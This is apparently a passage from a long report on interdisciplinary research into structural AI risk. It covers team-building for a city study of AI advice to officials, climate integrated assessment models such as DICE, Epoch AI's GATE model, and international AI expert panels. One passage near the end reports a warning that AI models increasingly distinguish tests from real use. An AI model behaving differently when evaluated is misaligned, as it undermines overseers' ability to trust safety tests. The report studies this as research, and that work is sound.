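The experiment would miss some of the most important changes. The sociologist could observe whether managers have stopped reading the files because the model seems reliable. The machine learning researcher could compare saved instructions to detect whether the supplier has told the model to favour cheap repairs. The theorist might argue that it hardly matters if the model changes which pothole the city fills first, but that changing which neighbourhoods get money matters a great deal, because councillors are supposed to answer for those decisions.

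### Before the data arrive

The team could start with a Toolbox workshop, in which members rate how far they agree with statements about research, discuss their differences and rate the statements again. Researchers often wrongly assume that their colleagues share their idea of a sound method or reliable evidence, as the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences' *Toolbox dialogue approach* explains. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, which runs such workshops, adapts the statements to each team and afterwards discusses a written report with the members, according to *Toolbox Sessions*.

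For the city project, one statement might be "The city's records can show who made a decision." The economist strongly agrees, but the sociologist strongly disagrees. They find that the economist takes "who made a decision" to mean the person whose name is on the file, while the sociologist takes it to mean the person whose opinion prevailed, so they decide to record both. Another statement might be "This study should still be useful if AI surpasses people at most work within five years." The machine learning researcher may think this is essential and the sociologist may think it's a distraction. They don't have to settle this, because whoever is right, saving the test cases would let others repeat the tests on later models.

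*Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue* draws on 20 Toolbox workshops and reports that participants formed more beliefs about the issues and that the groups became more aware of their own thinking. These effects are useful for an afternoon session, but they do not show that the teams went on to do better research.

The next step is a written agreement. The 2015 report cites research showing that teams do better when they discuss coordination explicitly and write down their aims, roles and procedures. Hall (2019), in *Comprehensive Collaboration Plans*, sets out ten subjects for such a plan, beginning with why the project needs a team at all. The National Cancer Institute's *Collaboration and Team Science* includes a template, and also wording for a job offer or pre-tenure agreement, which would help a sociologist without a permanent post. Four people probably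 need only two pages, covering:

- who does each task, and who takes over if that person leaves;
- who holds the data, and what the city may check before publication;
- the order of authors on each paper, and what would change it;
- how long members have to comment on a draft;
- each member's right to publish a short dissent.

Author order causes trouble because the disciplines read it differently. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, machine learning researchers put the main contributor first, and political theorists often write alone. If a joint article lists its authors alphabetically, an economist named Young who led the work could look like a minor contributor to a computer scientist on a hiring committee. A statement in the article of who did what would prevent this. The National Academies want journals to adopt clear rules on credit and disputes. Teams can also settle authorship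 early, though the case for doing so rests more on common sense than on experiments.

The team would also benefit from someone who knows two of the fields. In their 2017 draft on team size, Wu and colleagues found that unusual combinations of ideas became more common as teams grew to about eight or ten people, then less common. They inferred that teams combine distant ideas more easily when a few members have experience with them than when the ideas are spread across many specialists. A researcher who has done both programming and fieldwork may therefore help more than a fifth specialist.

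If the team can't find such a person, its members can learn enough to question one another's work. The machine learning researcher could spend a week in the street repairs office while the sociologist writes and runs 20 test cases. All four could classify the theorist's borderline cases separately, then compare answers. This takes time from everyone's own research, so the team needs to schedule it.

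### Eighteen months, with places to stop

| Months | Work | Likely failure | Early sign | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Workshop, written agreement, access to the city | Members accept a question that each understands differently | Their one-sentence summaries of it don't match | The city insists on approving the conclusions |
| 3–4 | Learning methods and testing the plan on 100 cases | Everyone goes back to working alone | Nobody can explain a colleague's method | The city's records don't show what the model advised |
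| 5–10 | Experiment, fieldwork and model tests; preprint in month 10 | The numbers take over, or the city changes models | Meetings never reach the field notes, or the supplier announces an upgrade | The model changes before 100 hidden-advice cases are complete |
| 11–14 | Joint analysis | Members explain away results they dislike | Someone calls a colleague's finding "just context" | Two meetings fail to produce an account that all four accept |
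| 15–18 | Writing | The joint article stalls while members finish their own | A month passes without a new draft | There is no full draft by month 17 |

The research can continue even if the joint work stops. If the model changes too early, the team can publish the first results as a pilot and continue the fieldwork, which may still show how officials adapt. If the analysis fails, members can publish separately and add a shared note on where they disagree. But if the city demands control over the conclusions, the team should leave before it has spent most of its own money.

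A short review at the end of each stage, which the National Academies also recommend, would give members a regular chance to raise the early signs. The sociologist should sometimes chair it, because otherwise whoever gets results first will tend to set the agenda.

The joint analysis needs a mixed team more than any other stage. Suppose the experiment shows that advice changes 12% of decisions, but every official tells the sociologist they ignore advice they disagree with. The economist may conclude that the officials are fooling themselves, while the sociologist may conclude that the experiment was artificial. The two researchers could go back to the officials whose provisional decisions had most often differed from the hidden advice and ask them to talk through those cases. Some might say they had missed something that the model had taken into account. Others might admit they accepted the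 advice because overruling it meant writing a justification, and they had 30 more files to finish that day.

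## Joining technical and social models, with climate research as the example

The four researchers in the city can settle a disagreement by going back to ask the officials. Nobody can do that for a question such as how AI might change wages, tax revenue and government across a country over 30 years. To study it, researchers would have to join models from several fields, using one field's results as the next field's inputs. Climate researchers have done this since about 1990 with integrated assessment models, which link natural or technical processes to the economy so that governments can compare policies.

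### How DICE works

The most widely used of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version. The model runs in five-year steps, and each step follows the same chain of calculations.

1. Output. Workers, machines and technology produce the world's goods and services.
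2. Emissions. Each dollar of output releases some greenhouse gas, though less as technology improves.
3. Temperature. The gases build up and trap heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually warms the planet by 3 °C.
4. Damage. Warming destroys part of the output.
5. Policy. The world can pay to prevent emissions, and the cost rises steeply. In 2020, preventing all of them would have taken 11% of output, but preventing half would have taken only about 1.8%.

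People consume part of what is left and invest the rest, which determines how many machines there are at the next step. A computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes total human welfare over centuries. DICE projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 with current policies and 2.6 °C on the best path it finds, which is still above the 2 °C limit in the 2015 Paris agreement. Following that path instead of current policies is worth $120 trillion, slightly less than a year of world output.

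### One contested number

In the 2016 version of DICE, as *The mortality cost of carbon* points out, climate change affected society through only one equation. The 2023 version keeps that structure. At a warming of *T* degrees, the share of output lost is

0.003467 × *T*².

At 3 °C this is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1%. The table repeats the calculation with other coefficients. The last column applies each loss to an economy of $774 trillion, the size that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) projected for 2100 in a working-paper version of the same article.

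| Source of the coefficient | Coefficient | Loss at 3 °C | Yearly loss in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 1992 | 0.001478 | 1.3% | $10 trillion |
| DICE, 2016 | 0.00227 | 2.0% | $16 trillion |
| DICE, 2023 | 0.003467 | 3.1% | $24 trillion |
| A rival review by Howard and Sterner | 0.01 | 9% | $70 trillion |

The older coefficients are from *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025), while *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) gives the 2016 coefficient as 0.00236. Barrage and Nordhaus's new coefficient is about 1.5 times the 2016 one on either paper's figure, although they describe it as almost twice as large. The 2 °C limit passes DICE's cost-benefit test with Howard and Sterner's estimate, so the choice of one number can determine whether the model supports the Paris target.

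The evidence leaves a lot of room for that choice. *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* (Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017) combined the published estimates and found a loss of 2.04% at 3 °C, plus or minus 2.21 points, a range that includes a small gain. The 2023 figure combines 1.62 points from an updated survey, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and half a point that Barrage and Nordhaus added themselves to allow for whatever the studies left out. They note that the studies generally omit social unrest. So the harm that warming might do through institutions, which a political scientist would ask about first, enters the model as an unspecified part of a half-point guess.

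### What future harm is worth today

Economists usually count a dollar of damage in 2100 as less than a dollar today. People may care less about later generations, and later generations will probably be richer, so that a dollar matters less to them. The usual formula for the yearly discount rate combines both reasons:

*r* = *ρ* + *φg*,

where *ρ* is the discount for distance in time alone, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *φ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The working paper sets *ρ* at 1% and *φ* at 1.5, so growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 4%.

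The value today of damage in *t* years is the damage divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of about 1.4%, and DICE starts at 4.5%. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at 1.4% and about $12 billion at 4.5%, so someone who accepts the lower rate should be willing to pay about 20 times as much to prevent it. The gap between the two models is narrower because the rate in DICE falls over time. At 3.9%, its average to 2100 in the working paper, the damage is worth about $22 billion.

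Nordhaus bases the discount rate on the returns that investors earn, while Stern based it on the ethical argument that a person's welfare should count about equally whenever they live. In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, Nordhaus tried Stern's discounting in the 2016 version of DICE. The social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, rose from $31 to $197. Much of this disagreement is about values, so more climate data would not resolve it.

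### How separate fields share scenarios

Most climate researchers cooperate more loosely, by using the same descriptions of the future instead of building a model like DICE. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five such descriptions: a sustainable world, a middle road, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid growth on fossil fuels. Each includes a story about politics and technology, and figures for population, education and income.

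For the regional rivalry pathway, for example, demographers estimate population and economists estimate income. Energy modellers use both to calculate emissions, climate scientists use the emissions to calculate temperatures, and crop scientists then estimate harvests. Each group has to accept the previous group's numbers but doesn't have to learn its methods, so people who have never met can compare results. The study of insurers that lists DICE's coefficients uses the pathways to project Australia's economy, and *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* takes population, productivity and emissions from them to test climate policy.

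The chain runs in only one direction, which is a drawback. If failed harvests caused a war, the pathway's population and income figures would stay the same, because its designers left out the effects of climate change. Structural risk depends heavily on this kind of feedback, where effects change their own causes.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies created in 1988, assesses the resulting research but does none itself. Its volunteer authors work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Governments then approve each summary line by line. This is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but it also makes the summary hard for them to disown.

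### False precision and missing risks

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks integrated assessment models do more harm than good. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he says modellers made up the damage function "out of thin air" and can get almost any result by changing the discount rate. Nordhaus had estimated the social cost of carbon at $11, while Stern's results implied more than $200, mainly because they used different discount rates. Pindyck also objects to the usual remedy of running a model thousands of times with randomly varied inputs, because varying the inputs doesn't help if nobody knows the right equation.

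Pindyck would ask experts directly about catastrophes. In one example, they give a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in 50 years' time, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5, or 7.5%. Dividing the value of avoiding it by the emission cuts required gives a rough carbon price. The calculation still needs a discount rate, and the experts could be wrong, but anyone can see how the answer was calculated.

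Stern and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that the standard models understate the case for action because they handle extreme risks, inequality and market failures badly. They preferred to choose a temperature limit based on those risks and then calculate the carbon price needed to meet it. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) adds that the kind of equilibrium DICE assumes prevents it from producing an economic collapse, however severe the damage.

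In 2020, Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool criticised how funding for climate research had been allocated. They reported that natural and technical scientists had received 770% more than social scientists between 1990 and 2018, and that only 0.12% of all research funding had gone to the social science of reducing emissions. A gap of almost nine to one is hard to justify when much of the remaining problem is getting people and governments to act, although some gap makes sense because satellites and laboratories cost more than interviews.

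Some modellers reply that experts who reject formal models still rely on mental models, which nobody can inspect. Barrage and Nordhaus say that a model can clarify a trade-off without copying reality, and that different models produce similar carbon costs when they use the same discount rate. That similarity is reassuring about the models, but it also supports Pindyck's claim that the results depend mostly on the discount rate.

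Other researchers have rebuilt the models. In 2022, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* used new climate, damage and discounting methods to estimate that cost at $185 a ton, with a range of $44 to $413. The US government was using $51 at the time. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) runs five different damage functions. Readers can see which conclusions hold when the function changes, although this doesn't show that any of the functions is right.

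DICE's record suggests that its economic projections are more likely to go wrong than its temperature projections. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus compare the 1992 version's projections for 2015 with recent figures. The projected temperature rise was almost exactly right, at 1.17 °C against 1.15 °C, but they call the history of the model's output projections "a complete disaster". The 1992 version put world output in 2015 at $42 trillion, compared with $118 trillion in the latest version. A large part of that gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, and the rest from the pessimism about growth that was common when Nordhaus built the model.

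### Putting AI into the models

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a model of the economy and climate, and considers two cases. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did, it adds 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 under weak climate policy. If it resembles a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8 °C, and the resulting climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only about 1%.

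In the larger case, warming reaches 4.2 °C, although Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their damage function above 4 °C. The model also treats automation as a rise in the share of income that goes to owners of capital. It leaves out how income is distributed among people, so it can show workers' combined share shrinking but not how individual workers are affected.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model built specifically for AI. It has three modules:

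- AI development. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- Automation. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of task and supplies more "digital workers" for each.
- The economy. People, AI and machines produce output, and some of the proceeds pay for more AI.

The loop in GATE can speed itself up. Users can change the model's assumptions on a website, and each set of assumptions produces curves for growth, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. Automation arrives abruptly if the easiest tasks need nearly as much computing power to automate as the hardest, and takes far longer if the gap is wide. Users can also simulate a cap on training runs or a tax on chips to see how much either delays automation. Nobody knows how much computing power full automation needs, so this number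 plays much the same role in GATE as the damage coefficient does in DICE.

Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its projected automation too fast, and AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its projected growth too slow. Including that effect would often make future consumption infinite, which the method cannot handle. So DICE and GATE both exclude the most extreme outcomes partly for mathematical convenience.

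GATE also leaves out politics. A single benevolent planner makes every investment decision, so companies do not compete and nobody lobbies or votes. Displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave work for good, and in both cases the planner maximises the consumption of one representative household. If 100 people each consume 1 unit, and AI then triples output while taking 80 of their jobs, average consumption is 3 whether everyone shares the gains or five owners keep nearly all of them, so these outcomes are identical in GATE. Gradual disempowerment depends on competition and on who gets the income, so researchers cannot use GATE to test it. Epoch AI names markets and competition as priorities for later versions, but a political module would probably need people from outside economics and computer science.

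### Two panels of experts

AI has no equivalent of the IPCC, but two bodies do part of the same work. World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit in Britain. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), involved more than 100 experts, including people who seldom write together. One of its two lead writers was Carina Prunkl, who had argued in 2020 against dividing AI's harms into near-term and long-term. The other writers include contributors to *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*, as well as Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology.

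About 17 of the 24 senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers. Three are well-known academic social scientists: Daron Acemoglu in economics, Helen Margetts in political science and Alondra Nelson in sociology.

The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Only about 12 of its 52 pages on risks deal with what it calls systemic risks, in one chapter on labour markets and another on human autonomy. A foreword by an Indian minister lists concentration of power among the subjects, but no chapter covers it. The independent writers control the text and the governments' nominees only comment on it, which makes the report quicker to produce than an IPCC assessment and easier for governments to ignore.

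The United Nations panel has a wider remit. The General Assembly chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Minkara reports that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists their fields as core technology, applications, security, and policy and ethics. The list does not include economics, sociology or history, though some members may have trained in them. One co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist.

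The panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel mainly warned that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. This warning is closer to the concerns of AI ethics than most of the *International AI Safety Report* is. The panel will report every year but, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, will not prescribe policy.

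### Modules for structural risk

An assessment of structural AI risk would need at least seven modules. In the table, a "law" means a regularity reliable enough to put in a model.

| Module | What it passes on | What researchers can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tasks AI can do, and their cost | Test scores, computing power | A law linking test scores to useful work |
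| Adoption | Who uses AI, and for what | Surveys, sales | A law for how fast organisations adopt it |
| Work and income | Wages and profits | National accounts | Agreement on what happens near full automation |
| Public finance | Revenue by source | Tax records | A way to predict where companies will book profits |
| Political power | Whether citizens can change what the state does | Elections, experts' ratings of democracy | An agreed measure, and a law linking it to revenue |
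| Culture | What people believe and want | Opinion surveys | An agreed measure of AI's influence |
| Response | Strikes, votes and new laws | Historical records | A law for when resistance succeeds |

The third module could draw on growth models of automation, and the links between modules could draw on the study of cascades. The last module addresses Jedlička's complaint that accounts of AI catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse.

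Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. It taxes wages at 25% and profits at 10%, so tax revenue is 19 units, 79% of it from wages. AI then raises output to 130 and cuts the share going to wages to 40%. Wages fall to 52 and profits rise to 78. Tax revenue increases to 20.8, but only 62.5% of it comes from wages.

A finance ministry could do all of this with its own records. The political module then needs an estimate of how much less a government will listen to its citizens when wages supply 62.5% of its revenue instead of 79%. Someone who accepts rentier state theory would enter a substantial effect, while a sceptic might enter zero. If the team picked a number in between and reported that accountability would fall by 8.3%, it would deserve Pindyck's criticism. The team should run the model with each side's number and publish both results.

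It may be better to start with shared scenarios than with a joint model. Bengio and colleagues already describe AI progress to 2030 as slowing, continuing at its recent pace or accelerating dramatically. A useful set of scenarios for structural risk would also describe society, as the climate pathways do. For example, two scenarios could both assume rapid progress, with three companies owning the leading models in one and many public bodies owning them in the other. For each scenario, an economist could then estimate wages, a political scientist could ask who could remove a government, and a safety researcher could ask how the models might fail. Unlike the climate pathways, these scenarios would need a second round, in which the economist revises the wage estimates after reading what the political scientist expects.

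### How AI differs from carbon

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so researchers can use one number, tons emitted, to link a power station in China to a harvest in Australia. AI has no comparable measure. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but the same chips can screen for cancer or track dissidents, and better algorithms change what a given amount of computing power can do. Putting a single price on computing power, as a carbon tax does on emissions, would therefore be a poor way to reduce political harm.

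AI also changes much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of programming task AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in about a year. The most recent IPCC assessment took about eight years, and a single time step in DICE covers five. Models of AI would need updating at least every few months, which few social scientists could manage alongside their other work.

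For a modeller, the hardest difference between AI and the climate is that AI systems and their owners both respond to policy. Companies respond to a carbon tax too, but the atmosphere does not change its behaviour when someone measures it. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a rule based on test results could change the results without making the models safer. A company that faces a limit on the size of its training runs can put more computing power into running its models instead. Forecasts can also alter what they predict, as when a forecast of rapid automation attracts the investment that brings it about.

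The choice of discount rate matters less when the harm comes sooner. If $1 trillion of damage happens in 10 years, it is worth $870 billion today at 1.4% and $644 billion at 4.5%. These values differ by a factor of about 1.35, compared with 20 if the damage happens in 100 years. But explosive growth would widen the disagreement again. If AI made consumption grow by 15% a year, the formula with the working paper's values would give a discount rate of 23.5%, and the same damage in 10 years would be worth only $121 billion today. That would make sense if everyone were becoming rich, but average growth would be the wrong number to use for people who had lost their wages and received none of the gains.

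Researchers can also check short-term forecasts. In 2027, a team could predict how many people in a country will lose office jobs by 2029, how much wage tax the country will collect and how often its courts will overrule decisions that officials made with AI. If only the third prediction failed, the team would know which link in its model to correct while it still had funding.
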